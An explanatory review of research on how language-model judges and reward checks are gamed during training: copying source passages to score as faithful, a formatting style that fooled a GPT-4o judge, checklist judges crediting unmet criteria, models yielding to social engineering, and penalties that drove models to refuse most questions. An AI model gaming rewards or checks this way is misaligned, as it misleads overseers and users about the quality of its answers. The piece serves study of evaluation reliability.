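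In 193 trials across eight frontier models, the model changed its verdict. The change was legitimate in 144 of them. In the other 49, the model gave in to social engineering, meaning manipulation by someone who wanted a different verdict. The gate gave all 193 a perfect completeness score and blocked none.

The gate's 100% pass rate may mean that the requirement worked as an instruction and got the models to address all the evidence. But the purpose of addressing the evidence is to base the verdict on it, and a complete response did not show that a model had done so. The 49 bad verdicts passed along with the 144 good ones, so a pass was not a sign of sound judgment.

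Some models expressed suspicion in their written output and then changed the verdict anyway. The gate missed this because it checked only completeness. The paper proposes an index that uses such signals from the content, and reports an AUROC of 0.934. This means that, given a random legitimate revision and a random capitulation, the index ranks them correctly about 93% of the time. The gate gave every case the same score, so it did no better than chance at distinguishing them.

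The estimate is uncertain because it is based on only 49 capitulations, and its 95% confidence interval runs from 0.899 to 0.966. Using the index as a gate would also require a cut-off, and any cut-off will probably pass some capitulations or fail some legitimate revisions. Still, the result suggests that the gate failed because of what it measured, since the same output contained the evidence needed to tell the two apart.

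### When copying counts as accuracy

Researchers have long used overlap between texts as a simple stand-in for quality. According to *Reward Models are Metrics in a Trench Coat* (2025), early reinforcement learning for translation, image captions and summaries rewarded models for sharing words with a reference text, which led to reward hacking. Researchers are using the same shortcut again to evaluate retrieval-augmented generation, in which a system searches for documents and writes an answer from them. Judges often grade these answers without a reference answer, by checking whether the retrieved passages support them.

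Nagori (2026), in *Scrutinizing the Scrutinizer*, trained question-answering models on low-compute, word-based proxies for the criteria that automated judges apply. The models learned to copy their source passages. On PubMedQA, a set of questions about biomedical research, they averaged 0.21 accuracy, compared with 0.51 for models without this training. Nagori counted only answers that a model stated itself, so a copied passage that contained the conclusion did not count as correct. Across twelve retrained models, those that copied more tended to be less accurate (a correlation of −0.74). A judge without a reference answer would still correctly rate the copied text as highly faithful to the source.

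RAGAS Faithfulness, an automatic score for how well the source supports an answer, returned no result for 28–41% of the answers from models that copied heavily, compared with 4–7% of the untrained models' answers to the same questions. A developer who looked only at the average score would be judging the heavily copying models on a smaller and possibly unrepresentative share of their answers.

Nagori then tested a common defence, a penalty on output format, in a controlled experiment that crossed the penalty with another measure, which the paper calls cleaning, and repeated each combination with six matched random seeds. With cleaning alone, the copy rate was 0.27. With the penalty, it was 0.99. One plausible explanation is that text copied from a journal is already well formatted, so the penalty made other tricks less effective and left copying as the easiest way to score.

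Models also learned some harmless gaming, such as repeating the question inside a marked part of the answer, which did not reduce accuracy. When a model stated its answer first and then copied text, the answer was still there, though the output was more cluttered. Accuracy fell when copied text took the answer's place. A developer who finds a model gaming a check should therefore look at whether the trick has displaced anything useful before deciding how much it matters.

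### How a penalty moves the problem

*Copying Is Not Grounding* (Pham, Vu and colleagues, 2026) reports copying under a more sophisticated check. The reward was the share of an answer's sentences that the retrieved passages supported, as determined by a small language model trained for this task. This check accounts for meaning, which a count of shared words does not, but neither measures whether the answer is useful.

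Copied sentences almost always pass. In one set of responses with human labels, the passages failed to support 12.2% of the sentences that models wrote themselves and only 1.9% of those they copied. If $s_a$ is the share of a model's own sentences that have support, $s_c$ the same share for copied sentences and $\rho$ the proportion of sentences copied, the reward is

$$R=s_a+\rho\,(s_c-s_a).$$

With the human-labelled figures, an answer with no copying would earn 0.878 on average, a half-copied answer 0.93, and a fully copied answer 0.981. The reward rises with copying even though the model's own sentences are no more reliable.

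The researchers trained Qwen3.5-9B on this reward, first without a defence and then with a KL penalty or a penalty on copying. The table gives the results on ASQA, a set of questions that call for long answers. Empty sentences are those the checker accepts from the question alone, such as "The song was released" in reply to a question about a song. The last column shows exact matches with known answers. All figures except the word count are percentages.

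| Training | Reward | Text copied | Words per answer | Empty sentences | Refusals | Exact match |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87.1 | 38.8 | 73.5 | 21.5 | 6.1 | 45.5 |
| Support reward | 98.9 | 72.8 | 13.7 | 18.1 | 0.0 | 27.6 |
| With KL penalty | 92.3 | 39.2 | 60.0 | 28.5 | 14.7 | 41.8 |
| With copy penalty | 92.0 | 11.8 | 36.9 | 67.4 | 64.5 | 20.2 |

Without a defence, the model wrote answers of about 14 words and copied most of them. The KL penalty kept copying near its original level, but refusals more than doubled and more sentences were empty. The copy penalty stopped most of the copying, but the model then declined almost two thirds of the questions and found fewer of the known answers than under any other reward in the table. In every case the reward was higher than before training.

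GRPO gives each answer a single reward, which makes this harder to correct. Pham and colleagues found that, among the sentences whose probability GRPO changed, it reinforced 75.5% of those that were the model's own work and were supported by the passages, 72.0% of the copied ones, and 58.8% of the empty ones.

One remedy gives credit to individual sentences. A sentence earns credit only if the model wrote it rather than copied it, it adds information beyond the question, and the passages support it. Training then compares that credit with the credit of all the sentences in the group of sampled answers. A copied or empty sentence earns the minimum, so training never reinforces it.

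The researchers tested this remedy on four models and five sets of questions. The error rate of the models' own sentences fell by a median of 38%, and the number of supported sentences they wrote rose by a median of 46%. Every other method the researchers tried led to some shortcut in nearly every setting. However, two language-model judges that compared whole answers rated the new ones only about as good as the untrained models' answers.

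Pham and colleagues changed what earns the reward, whereas the penalties that backfired left the faulty reward in place. A penalty discourages one way of exploiting the reward, so the model learns another during training. A model could presumably still game the new reward, for instance by rewording a passage just enough that it doesn't count as a copy.

### What code checks are good at

One advantage of code checks over language-model judges is that good writing doesn't sway them. *When the Judge Gets Played* (2026) describes a training run with Qwen3-4B in which GPT-4o judged answers to factual questions. Around step 400, the model's judged accuracy on a separate test, SimpleQA, jumped from about 5% to about 95%. The model had found a style that the judge accepted as correct, with headings, bullet points, bold type and a "Key context" label, but it had learned no new facts. Only 6.7% of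 the responses judged correct contained the reference answer.

A program that searches a response for a known answer ignores the headings. It may miss a correct answer that is worded differently, so 6.7% could be somewhat too low, but paraphrases are unlikely to explain most of such a large gap. This was one run among several, and the other models and reward mixtures behaved normally. Zhou (2026) argues in *More Convincing, Not More Correct* that the weakness is structural when a model trains on its own judgments with no reference answer, because the model cannot reliably tell whether an answer it has been shown is correct.

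The exact-match scores in the experiment by Pham and colleagues were useful for the same reason. They fell from 45.5 to 27.6 while the reward climbed to 98.9, exposing a failure that the reward hid. Persuasive wording is also unlikely to affect programs that count words, test whether a file opens or check whether an agent really sent an email. These checks work best when the property they test is close to what the user wants, such as matching the known answer to a factual question. How many numbers an explanation contains has little to do with its quality, and IFBench's program would have failed an excellent explanation that contained six.

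## When the judge credits a criterion that was not met

Code checks apply a criterion exactly as worded, but language-model judges can credit a criterion that an answer doesn't meet. Early examples were crude. *Cheating Automatic LLM Benchmarks* (2024) reported that a model which gave every question the same irrelevant answer could reach top-ranked scores on three popular benchmarks, and called for safeguards against cheating. In *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025) found that many judges accepted nearly empty answers as correct, even when they had a reference answer for comparison. Zhao's team then trained two judges to reject such answers. These judges accepted almost none of them and still agreed closely with human graders on ordinary answers.

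A fluent, relevant answer that does most of what a criterion asks is harder to catch.

### How often judges are wrong

Mahmoud and colleagues measured this kind of error before and during training. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small model, on 12,519 medical prompts and, in separate runs, on 19,806 science prompts. Each prompt had its own checklist, and in a sample of 500 prompts the checklists averaged about 26 criteria. As the reference judge, they used a panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, which they did not use in training.

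To choose the training judges, they had several models grade the untrained model's answers to 1,000 prompts in each field and compared the verdicts with the panel's majority vote. The table shows the results for five of these models as percentages of all verdicts.

| Judge | Agrees with panel, medicine | Agrees with panel, science | False credits, medicine | False credits, science | Missed credits, medicine | Missed credits, science |
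|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 92.6 | 93.0 | 4.4 | 4.1 | 3.0 | 2.9 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 92.1 | 92.1 | 4.8 | 5.5 | 3.2 | 2.4 |
| GPT-5-nano | 89.4 | 84.8 | 7.7 | 13.0 | 2.9 | 2.2 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 82.9 | 75.8 | 10.3 | 19.8 | 6.8 | 4.4 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 61.9 | 67.5 | 37.1 | 31.0 | 1.0 | 1.5 |

The weak training judge was GPT-4o-mini, and the strong one was GPT-OSS-120B. The strong judge costs much more to run, which is one reason developers still train with weak ones.

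When false credits are 10% of a judge's verdicts, they make up a much larger share of the credits it awards. Suppose a set of answers meets 30 criteria out of 100. A judge that misses 7 of these and wrongly credits 10 others awards 33 credits, and almost a third of them are false. This share grows as a model's answers get weaker, because there are more unmet criteria to credit by mistake.

These figures depend on the panel being right. Mahmoud's team checked the panel against about 3,200 expert verdicts in each of two fields, medicine and science. They measured agreement by macro-F1, which gives equal weight to the criteria the experts passed and those they failed; a perfect score is 100. The three panel members scored between 79.4 and 81.3, within the range of agreement between human graders. GPT-OSS-120B scored about 80 in both fields, and GPT-4o-mini scored 76.3 in medicine and 74.5 in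 science.

So the strong judge matched the experts as well as the panel did, and the weak judge was only four to seven points behind. The two comparisons are not exactly equivalent, because the experts had marked different answers, written by older models. But the large gap in the table may partly reflect habits that frontier models share and human experts don't. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) similarly found that judges agreed more with one another than with the reference labels on all seven of its graded-score datasets. The panel's rejection of a credit is therefore good evidence of an error, but not proof.

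Average accuracy also hides how much judges differ on difficult cases. *RubricEval* (Pan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) collected 3,486 verdicts on whether a response met a single criterion, and labelled a verdict hard if four judges still disagreed after looking at that criterion alone. With met and unmet criteria weighted equally, GPT-4o's accuracy was 84.4% on the easy verdicts and 56.0% on the hard ones, where chance is 50%. On the hard verdicts, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 55.7% and Gemini 3 Pro scored 83.0%. OpenAI's o3 scored highest, at 84.8%, but it was one of the two models that had set the labels for the hard cases.

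### Counting false credit during training

When a judge's score goes up in training, some of the increase is real. To find out how much is not, Mahmoud and colleagues looked only at credits the model had just won. Every 25 training steps they saved a checkpoint and had it answer the same 300 test prompts. They then calculated what they call the exploitation rate:

$$E=\frac{\sum_k w_k\,N_k\,J_k}{\sum_k w_k\,N_k}$$

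The sums run over every criterion for every test prompt, and $w_k$ is the criterion's weight. $N_k$ is 1 if the training judge credits the criterion now but did not at the previous checkpoint, and 0 otherwise. $J_k$ is 1 if all three panel members reject the criterion, and 0 otherwise. The exploitation rate is therefore the share, by weight, of newly credited criteria that the whole panel rejects.

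In the case of the feverish child, suppose the training judge at first credits only the advice about drinks, which has a weight of 2. At the next checkpoint, it also credits naming the warning signs (weight 5) and explaining how the dose depends on weight (weight 3). All three panel members reject the credit for the warning signs, and two of the three reject the credit for the dose explanation. The new credit totals 8, of which 5 was unanimously rejected, so the rate is 5/8, or 63%. The advice about drinks doesn't count because the model had already earned credit for it.

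A majority vote would have rejected both new credits and put the rate at 100%. Mahmoud's team therefore describes its figures as lower bounds. They are lower bounds relative to a majority vote of the same panel, but human experts would probably accept some of the credits that the panel rejects.

Under the weak judge, the exploitation rate rose during training from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science, so by the end the panel unanimously rejected most of what the model was newly getting credit for. Under the strong judge, the rate stayed between 15% and 21% in medicine and between 19% and 28% in science, with no upward trend.

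Training with the weak judge did improve the model somewhat, as measured by the panel. In medicine, the panel's score for the model rose from 0.25 before training to 0.38 by step 250, then slipped to 0.36 by step 450. The weak judge's score kept rising until the end or close to it. Because the exploitation rate is a share, it rises when genuine gains stop, even if the judge makes no more mistakes than before. Here, genuine gains stopped and the number of false credits also grew.

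More capable models did not solve the problem. In repeats of the medical run under the weak judge, larger models (14 and 32 billion parameters) got higher scores from the panel, but their exploitation rates also started near 39% and rose by about 25 points. Each setup had only one training run, so it is unknown how much these figures would vary if the training were repeated.

HealthBench provided an outside check. The untrained model scored 0.214 on a fixed set of 1,000 conversations. The model trained under the weak judge reached 0.293 at step 200 and fell back to 0.277 by step 450. With the strong judge, the score climbed to 0.319 at step 350 and was still 0.316 at step 450. (The study's text puts the weak-judge model's loss at 25% of its gain, but its table of scores implies 19%.)

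Even with the weak judge, training improved the model's performance on HealthBench. The judge's errors made the improvement smaller than with the strong judge and led to a slow decline that the training score did not show. But HealthBench also grades by checklist, and when panel members compared answers without a checklist, they usually preferred the untrained model's.

### What the false credits have in common

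The four runs produced 53,447 false credits. For each one, Mahmoud and colleagues gave GPT-5.4 the criterion, the training judge's explanation and the panel's three explanations, and asked it for one sentence explaining why the judge was wrong. They then grouped these sentences into types. The examples below are invented and continue the case of the feverish child.

| Why the judge was wrong | Share | Criterion | Answer that wrongly gets credit |
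|---|---|---|---|
| One of two requirements is missing | 32.9% | Says when to call a doctor and when to call an ambulance | Says only when to call a doctor |
| Too few items | 3.1% | Describes three signs of dehydration | Describes one |
| The answer only implies the claim | 17.9% | Warns against aspirin | Recommends paracetamol and never mentions aspirin |
| The reason or qualification is missing | 16.6% | Explains why the child needs frequent drinks | Recommends drinks without giving a reason |
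| A related idea replaces the required one | 8.3% | Describes a rash that doesn't fade under pressure | Describes an itchy rash |
| The topic is right but the claim is missing | 21.1% | States that the dose depends on the child's weight | Says to be careful with the dose |

In the first two rows, which make up 36.0% of the total, the judge credited a compound criterion when only part of it was met. In the next two (34.6%), the judge treated implied content as if the answer had stated it. In the last two (29.4%), the judge matched the answer too loosely. The boundaries are not sharp. For example, a criterion that asks for a recommendation and a reason could belong in the first row or the fourth.

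In nearly all of these examples, a knowledgeable reader could fill in what is missing. A doctor who reads "be careful with the dose" knows what that involves, but the parent doesn't, and the criterion was there to make sure the answer explained it.

The grading prompt required an answer to satisfy every part of a compound criterion, except that one example was enough when the examples were introduced by "such as", "for example" or "including". The panel worked from the same prompt, so a difference in instructions can't explain why it rejected these credits. Some disputes may come from the exception, because "including" can introduce either examples or requirements. For the rest, repeating the instruction is unlikely to help much, but splitting the criterion in two would remove the problem.

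The weak judge awarded about seven times as many false credits as the strong one, but each type made up nearly the same share of each judge's false credits. These shares also barely changed during training or between medicine and science. Mahmoud's team concludes that these are basic limits of checklist grading rather than quirks of one model. That may be right, but some of the uniformity could come from the models used to classify the failures, since GPT-5.4 described every failure and a smaller model from the same family sorted the descriptions.

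### A stopping signal that needs no outside judge

Running three frontier models on every criterion at every checkpoint is expensive, so Mahmoud and colleagues looked for a warning sign in the model's own probabilities. They found one, which they call the self-internalization gap.

The idea is to compare how the model answers with and without the checklist in front of it. At each checkpoint, the researchers put the checklist into the model's instructions and had it write ten answers to each of 300 prompts. They then computed the average log-probability per token of each answer twice. The first value, $\ell^{\text{list}}$, is how likely the model finds the answer when it can see the checklist. The second, $\ell^{\text{alone}}$, is how likely it finds the same answer when it sees only the user's question. The gap is the average difference over all the answers:

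$$\Delta=\operatorname{mean}\left(\ell^{\text{alone}}-\ell^{\text{list}}\right)$$

The gap is normally negative because the answers fit the checklist, so the model assigns them a lower probability without it. If $\ell^{\text{list}}$ is −1.0 and $\ell^{\text{alone}}$ is −1.3, the gap is −0.3, so a typical token is about 74% as likely without the checklist as with it. As the model learns to meet the checklist's criteria unprompted, the gap moves towards zero.

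This works only if the answers written with the checklist are good, and they were. With the checklist in its instructions, even the untrained medical model scored 0.75 with the panel, compared with 0.25 without it. Training under the weak judge never raised the model's unaided answers above 0.38. The answers written with the checklist stayed good throughout training, so the gap did not close merely because they got worse.

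Within each of the four runs, the gap and the panel's score correlated at 0.91 to 0.97. Any two measures that rise quickly and then level off will correlate strongly, so the timing of the peaks is stronger evidence. In every run, the gap was closest to zero within 100 steps of the panel's highest score. The weak judge's own score peaked at or near the end of training, so it gave no indication that training should stop earlier.

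Longer answers don't explain the result. Answers in medicine grew to 4.1 times their original length under the weak judge and 2.8 times under the strong one. If length were closing the gap, the gap should have closed more steadily under the weak judge, but there it stopped narrowing and then widened.

The practical benefit is modest so far. Across three model sizes, stopping where the gap was smallest lowered the panel score by at most 0.13% relative to the best checkpoint, while stopping at the training judge's peak lowered it by 0.45% to 1.81%. The signal doesn't identify which credits are false, and it can't detect omissions in the checklist because the comparison answers are written to satisfy that checklist.

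### Longer lists, more lenient judges

The judges in these experiments graded all the criteria for an answer in a single call, which is cheaper than one call per criterion. Other researchers have found that a judge's verdict on one criterion can change depending on which other criteria it is graded with.

*Aligning Judge Models to Be Logically Consistent Multi-Rule Interpreters* (Liao, Nadeem and colleagues, 2026) describes a parent who asks whether melatonin is safe for a 10-year-old and wants a simple answer without a lecture about consulting doctors. The reply gives a typical dose, calls short-term use generally safe and suggests trying it for a few weeks. The researchers asked Claude Haiku 5.5 whether this reply broke the rule "Provide information without giving regulated advice". Given only that rule, the model judged that the specific dose and the personal recommendation amounted to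 medical advice, and marked a violation. When the same rule was one of 57, the model considered the same question and noted a possible "minor concern" about a missing disclaimer, but found no violation.

The rules were a simplified version of OpenAI's Model Spec, the document that sets out how the company wants its models to behave. Such rules work like absence criteria, so a judge that overlooks a violation gives the reply undeserved credit. The Princeton-led team tested six judges on 500 conversations and repeated every verdict five times. Depending on the judge, between 65% and 79% of the rules got significantly different verdicts when judged in the full list than when judged alone, and almost all of the shifts were towards leniency. Many of the largest shifts were on style rules, such as "Be warm" and "Be creative", but all six judges also became more lenient about a rule that forbids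 a model from pursuing objectives it wasn't given.

They also counted how often a judge contradicted itself. Let $Y_C$ be the judge's verdict on the whole list and $Y_i$ its verdict on rule $i$ alone, with 1 for a violation, ½ for unsure and 0 for no violation. Breaking any rule breaks the list, so a consistent judge would satisfy

$$Y_C=\max_i Y_i.$$

With two rules, the judges failed this test in roughly 10–30% of conversations. With all 57, they failed it in 40–80%.

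Some of that growth comes simply from having more rules. If a judge that looks at one rule at a time raises a false alarm 2% of the time, independently for each rule, it will raise at least one in 4% of conversations with two rules and in 68% of those with 57. A judge could therefore get every verdict right when given the whole list and still look badly inconsistent by this measure. Such false alarms can't fully explain the melatonin case, where the judge reached opposite conclusions about one rule from the same facts. But the study had no correct answers to compare with, so it can't show whether judges are too lenient with long lists or too strict with single rules. For "Be creative", the judge could easily be too strict when it checks the rule alone.

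Liao and colleagues tried three ways of reducing the inconsistency:

- **Prompting.** Forcing the judge to give a verdict on every rule before its overall verdict helped three of the judges and made two worse, including Claude Haiku 5.5.
- **Training.** They used GRPO to reward the judge Gemma-4-31B when its verdict on the whole list matched its earlier verdicts on single rules. Inconsistency on new conversations fell from 70.9% to 37.5%. Only 3.7% of its verdicts on individual rules changed, so it had not simply altered those to fit.
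- **Rewriting the rules.** An automated process revised the list to make it less ambiguous, mainly by adding an order of priority and some exemptions. The two best revisions made 17.8% and 21.4% of conversations consistent, and made 4.0% inconsistent.

Stating priorities is no guarantee, because restoring the Model Spec's original ranking of its rules made three judges more consistent and two less.

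Ordinary checklists show the same instability on a smaller scale. Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Rubric Interference in LLM Judges via On-Policy Self-Distillation*, graded HealthBench answers on up to ten criteria, first one at a time and then all together. With Qwen3-32B as the judge, 88.7% of the individual verdicts stayed the same, but only 36% of the answers kept all of their verdicts. Random variation doesn't explain the changes, since repeated runs of the same test agreed at least 98% of the time. Training the judge to stick to its one-at-a-time verdicts raised agreement on HealthBench from 81.9% to 87.4% for an 8-billion-parameter model but didn't raise it for the 32-billion one.

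Grading one criterion at a time may also be more accurate, but this is less certain. Pan and colleagues found that it raised GPT-4.1's accuracy from 70.4% to 82.2%, and that of an older Qwen model from 69.9% to 77.4%. But their test design favours this result, because they kept only criteria on which judges had disagreed when grading whole lists, and took most of the labels from cases where the judges agreed once they saw the criterion alone. In the comparison with medical experts by Mahmoud's team, grading criteria one at a time changed agreement by less than 1.5 points.

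Grading criteria one at a time seems to make the choice of judge matter less. Pan and colleagues had three judges grade the same set of responses. Scores ranged from 55% to 80% when the judges graded the whole list at once without written reasoning, and from 62% to 74% when they graded each criterion separately with written reasoning. A benchmark score can depend as much on how the judge works as on the model being tested.

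### Checking whether a citation supports a claim

Judges can also match the topic instead of the claim when they check citations. In *Do You Need a Frontier Model as a Citation Verifier?*, Leung, Lumer and colleagues at PwC (2026) tested eight judges that could read the cited pages. They built a long report on 25 topics, from calculus to penguins, and altered about 60% of its claims. They changed dates, swapped causes and effects, exaggerated numbers and pointed some citations to the wrong page.

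The report contained 624 claim-citation pairs. For each pair, the judges had to decide whether the cited page was relevant and whether it supported the claim, for a total of 1,248 decisions. One altered claim cited a calculus textbook and said that the Taylor series, a way of approximating functions, is a finite sum. The textbook is relevant because it discusses Taylor series, but it defines them as infinite sums, so it doesn't support the claim.

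The judges rejected about 86% of the subtlest alterations, such as crediting a statement to the wrong person, and nearly all of the claims that were the opposite of the truth. They did better than the results from medicine and science might suggest. These judges had the source and a single narrow question, while a judge grading a medical answer usually has only the answer and a long checklist.

The judges also made the opposite mistake, rejecting 18% to 47% of the claims that were supported by their sources. Leung and colleagues conclude that this is the main problem, and warn that training on such verdicts could teach a model to hedge too much or cite too little. The eight judges' overall scores on support differed only within the margin of error, although the most expensive judge cost 49 times as much as the cheapest.

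That overall score, F1, combines both kinds of error and hides large differences between the judges. The published rates make it possible to work out roughly how two of them handled the 624 pairs, of which about 115 had real support:

| Judge | F1 | Supported claims accepted | Supported claims rejected | Unsupported claims accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 0.671 | 94 | 21 | 71 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 0.649 | 61 | 54 | 12 |

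GPT-OSS-120B fits the description of a judge that is too strict, but GPT-5.4-mini wrongly accepted more than three times as many claims as it wrongly rejected. About 43% of the claims it credited were unsupported, compared with 16% for GPT-OSS-120B. Both percentages would be lower for an ordinary report, in which most citations are sound, and a test on one artificial document can't settle which judge is better in general. But a developer who chose a training judge by F1 would pick GPT-5.4-mini, and a model trained on its verdicts would get credit for many more unsupported claims than one trained on GPT-OSS-120B's.

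## When every criterion is met and the answer is worse

Some bad answers would get full marks even from a judge that made no mistakes. Suppose an answer to the parent of the feverish child names the warning signs, explains that the dose depends on the child's weight, recommends frequent drinks and doesn't recommend aspirin. It earns 14 points out of 14. But it also says that a fever lasting more than a day means a bacterial infection. This is false, because viruses cause most childhood fevers, and many of those last for days. The parent may then seek antibiotics the child doesn't need.

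No criterion covers the cause of the fever, so rechecking the verdicts can't reveal this gap in the checklist. It may show up when the same judges compare answers with and without the checklist.

### The same judges, with and without the checklist

Mahmoud and colleagues ran this comparison on the medical model they had trained under their strong judge. Their panel of three frontier models compared the model's answers from before training and from the end of training on 500 prompts. The panel preferred the later answer on 85.8% of prompts when it used the checklist, but preferred the earlier answer on 78.4% when it didn't.

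When the two methods disagreed, the checklist almost always favored the trained model. On 432 prompts, a majority of the judges picked a winner under both methods. In 304 of these, the trained model's answer won with the checklist and lost without it, while the reverse happened in eight.

In the comparison without a checklist, the judges rated each answer from 1 to 7 on five qualities and then gave it an overall mark. They saw every pair in both orders, to cancel out any preference for the answer shown first. These are the averages across the three judges, with changes calculated before rounding:

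| Quality | Before training | After training | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 | +1.07 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 | −0.85 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 | −2.91 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 | −1.10 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 | −0.15 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 | −1.02 |

The researchers also report a slightly smaller overall decline of 0.95 for the same training run, based on a comparison of all four of their runs. This comparison apparently used GPT-5.4 as the only judge. Overall quality in medicine fell by 2.26 points under the weak training judge and by 0.95 under the strong one. In science, it fell by 1.65 and 0.31 points, respectively.

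The checklists were the same under both training judges, so the weak judge's errors probably account for most of the decline in its runs. The strong judge's errors may have contributed to the decline that remained, but they can't explain why the panel's preference changed. The panel applied the checklist itself, so its preference for the trained model came from the criteria.

### What the criteria rewarded

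Mahmoud's team suspects that the checklists focused too much on what to include and too little on what to avoid. Checklist writers can easily list facts that a good answer should contain, but nobody can list every way an answer might mislead. The researchers had a language model classify all 12,956 criteria for the 500 prompts. Presence criteria, which reward an answer for containing something, carried 90.2% of the weight, while absence criteria, which reward it for avoiding something, carried 8.6%. The rest fitted neither group.

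The next table shows how much of each type the model satisfied before and after training, as percentages by weight.

| Type of criterion | Share of weight | Satisfied before | Satisfied after |
|---|---|---|---|
| States a specific fact | 49.4 | 21.1 | 33.7 |
| Lists several items | 17.9 | 28.0 | 46.1 |
| Has a certain style or format | 11.3 | 54.2 | 59.9 |
| Gives safety advice | 8.4 | 25.6 | 60.4 |
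| Mentions a topic | 3.3 | 35.0 | 58.4 |
| **All presence criteria** | 90.2 | 27.6 | 42.5 |
| Avoids something specified | 5.0 | 59.4 | 53.0 |
| Contains no errors | 3.6 | 36.2 | 39.1 |
| **All absence criteria** | 8.6 | 51.6 | 49.6 |

Satisfaction rose by 14.9 points for presence criteria and fell by 2.0 for absence criteria. The largest gain was in safety advice, such as telling the user to consult a healthcare provider. The model gave this advice far more often after training, yet the holistic judges rated its answers slightly less safe.

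The weights alone can't explain the result. If each group of criteria had carried half the weight, the trained model's answers would still have scored about 6 points higher than the untrained model's, because scores on the absence criteria barely fell, although the holistic judges saw a serious decline. Scores on the criteria about errors even rose slightly, while the holistic rating for factual correctness fell by 0.85. Either these criteria missed most of the errors or the holistic judges were too harsh.

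The answers also grew from an average of 2,086 characters to 5,778. The researchers compared answers to the same prompt at different stages of training, so that differences in difficulty between prompts would not distort the results. Answers that satisfied more presence criteria tended to be longer (a correlation of 0.53) and to contain more false claims (0.20). But the share of claims that were false was unrelated to the number of criteria satisfied (−0.01), so the trained model seems to have made more false claims only because it made more claims overall.

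All of this evidence is correlational, as the researchers acknowledge. They didn't train a second model on checklists with more absence criteria, so they can't show that the imbalance caused the decline. Checklist grading also doesn't always reward length, since judges that used checklists in *Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence* (2026) didn't give longer answers higher scores.

The researchers repeated the analysis on HealthBench, where absence criteria carry 22.5% of the weight. Judges with and without the checklist agreed on 58.5% of the pairs that had a clear winner, compared with 27.8% in the earlier analysis. The overall holistic rating fell by only 0.24. The researchers consider these smaller effects consistent with HealthBench's better balance.

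That may explain why the two methods agreed more often, but it can't explain why quality fell less, because the model had not trained on HealthBench's checklists and the holistic judges didn't see them. A likelier reason is that the model's answers to these questions lengthened by a factor of only 1.7, instead of 2.8.

### Why unmeasured qualities can suffer

Economists have studied this problem in teacher pay. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, discuss proposals to pay teachers according to their students' test scores. Opponents feared that teachers would concentrate on the basic skills in the tests and neglect curiosity and creative thinking. In Holmstrom and Milgrom's model, the right level of performance pay depends on whether the two kinds of teaching compete for the teacher's attention.

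Let $B_1$ be the value of a little more effort on basic skills, and $B_2$ the value of a little more effort on creative thinking. If the tests measure the first effort exactly and nothing measures the second, the best rate of pay for measured effort is

$$\alpha = B_1 - B_2\,\frac{C_{12}}{C_{22}}.$$

$C_{12}$ is how much extra effort on one task raises the teacher's cost of doing more of the other. $C_{22}$ is how quickly the cost of extra effort on creative thinking rises as the teacher does more of it. Suppose $B_1$ is 3 and $B_2$ is 4. If the tasks compete and the ratio $C_{12}/C_{22}$ is ½, the school should pay 1, much less than the measured work is worth. If teaching one makes the other easier and the ratio is −½, it should pay 5.

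In an extreme case, the best performance pay is zero. Holmstrom and Milgrom describe a homeowner who can measure whether a building contractor finishes on time but can't measure the contractor's care. They assume that:

- the contractor can move attention freely between speed and care;
- the contractor will do a certain amount of work without a bonus;
- the job is worthless if it gets no care at all.

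Any bonus for speed would then draw all the contractor's attention away from care, so the homeowner does best to pay a fixed fee. Not training on the checklist at all is the equivalent for a language model. According to the holistic judges, that would have been better in all four runs by Mahmoud and colleagues.

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) examines what happens when an agent keeps optimizing an incomplete goal. In the paper's model, people value several attributes of the world, all of which draw on limited resources, but the agent's goal includes only some of them. If an omitted attribute is still above its minimum, the agent can lower it a little and use the freed resources to raise one that the goal includes. The process can therefore settle only when every omitted attribute is at its minimum.

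They illustrate this with a website that recommends content. Its designers care about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. The total value is the sum of the four, and their squares can't add up to more than 100. Suppose that none can fall below zero, that the site starts with 1 each for revenue and engagement and 7 each for diversity and well-being, and that the agent's goal is the sum of revenue and engagement.

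| Stage | Revenue | Engagement | Diversity | Well-being | Agent's goal | Total value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 1 | 7 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
| Midway | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| End | 7.1 | 7.1 | 0 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

Pursuing the incomplete goal helps somewhat at first, because the site had too little revenue and engagement. The agent then goes past the best balance and leaves the site worse off than at the start, while its own measure of success rises throughout.

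A second theorem gives conditions under which fully optimizing a fixed, incomplete goal eventually takes total value below any given level. The possible states above any given level of value must form a bounded set, which roughly means that pushing the world ever further in one direction eventually becomes impossible or undesirable. At least one omitted attribute must also be able to fall far enough.

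### How well the theory fits checklists

These results depend on attributes competing for something scarce. Conciseness and completeness compete, since each added fact makes an answer longer. It is less clear whether accuracy and completeness do. Almost half the weight in the medical checklists was on specific facts, and a model that learns to state more correct facts might also make fewer mistakes. If so, Holmstrom and Milgrom's analysis implies that rewarding the facts is more worthwhile. Space was probably not the scarce resource, because answers could run to 2,000 tokens and the average final answer was probably about 1,400.

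Real training also stops, and Mahmoud's team made only five passes through the prompts, with a small KL penalty. A checklist score can't rise above 1, and repeating a fact that has already earned its points adds nothing, whereas Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell assume that more of a listed attribute always raises the agent's score. The ceiling gave little protection in practice, because the trained model satisfied only 42.7% of the criteria by weight and could still gain a lot by satisfying more.

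The assumption of a fixed goal does hold, since the checklists never changed during training. But an answer can't be less accurate than completely wrong, so the unlimited loss in the second theorem can't literally occur here. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also prove that the harm disappears if the agent has to keep every omitted attribute constant and its goal matches people's preferences about the others. The theory explains how checklist training can make answers worse, but it doesn't show that this must happen.

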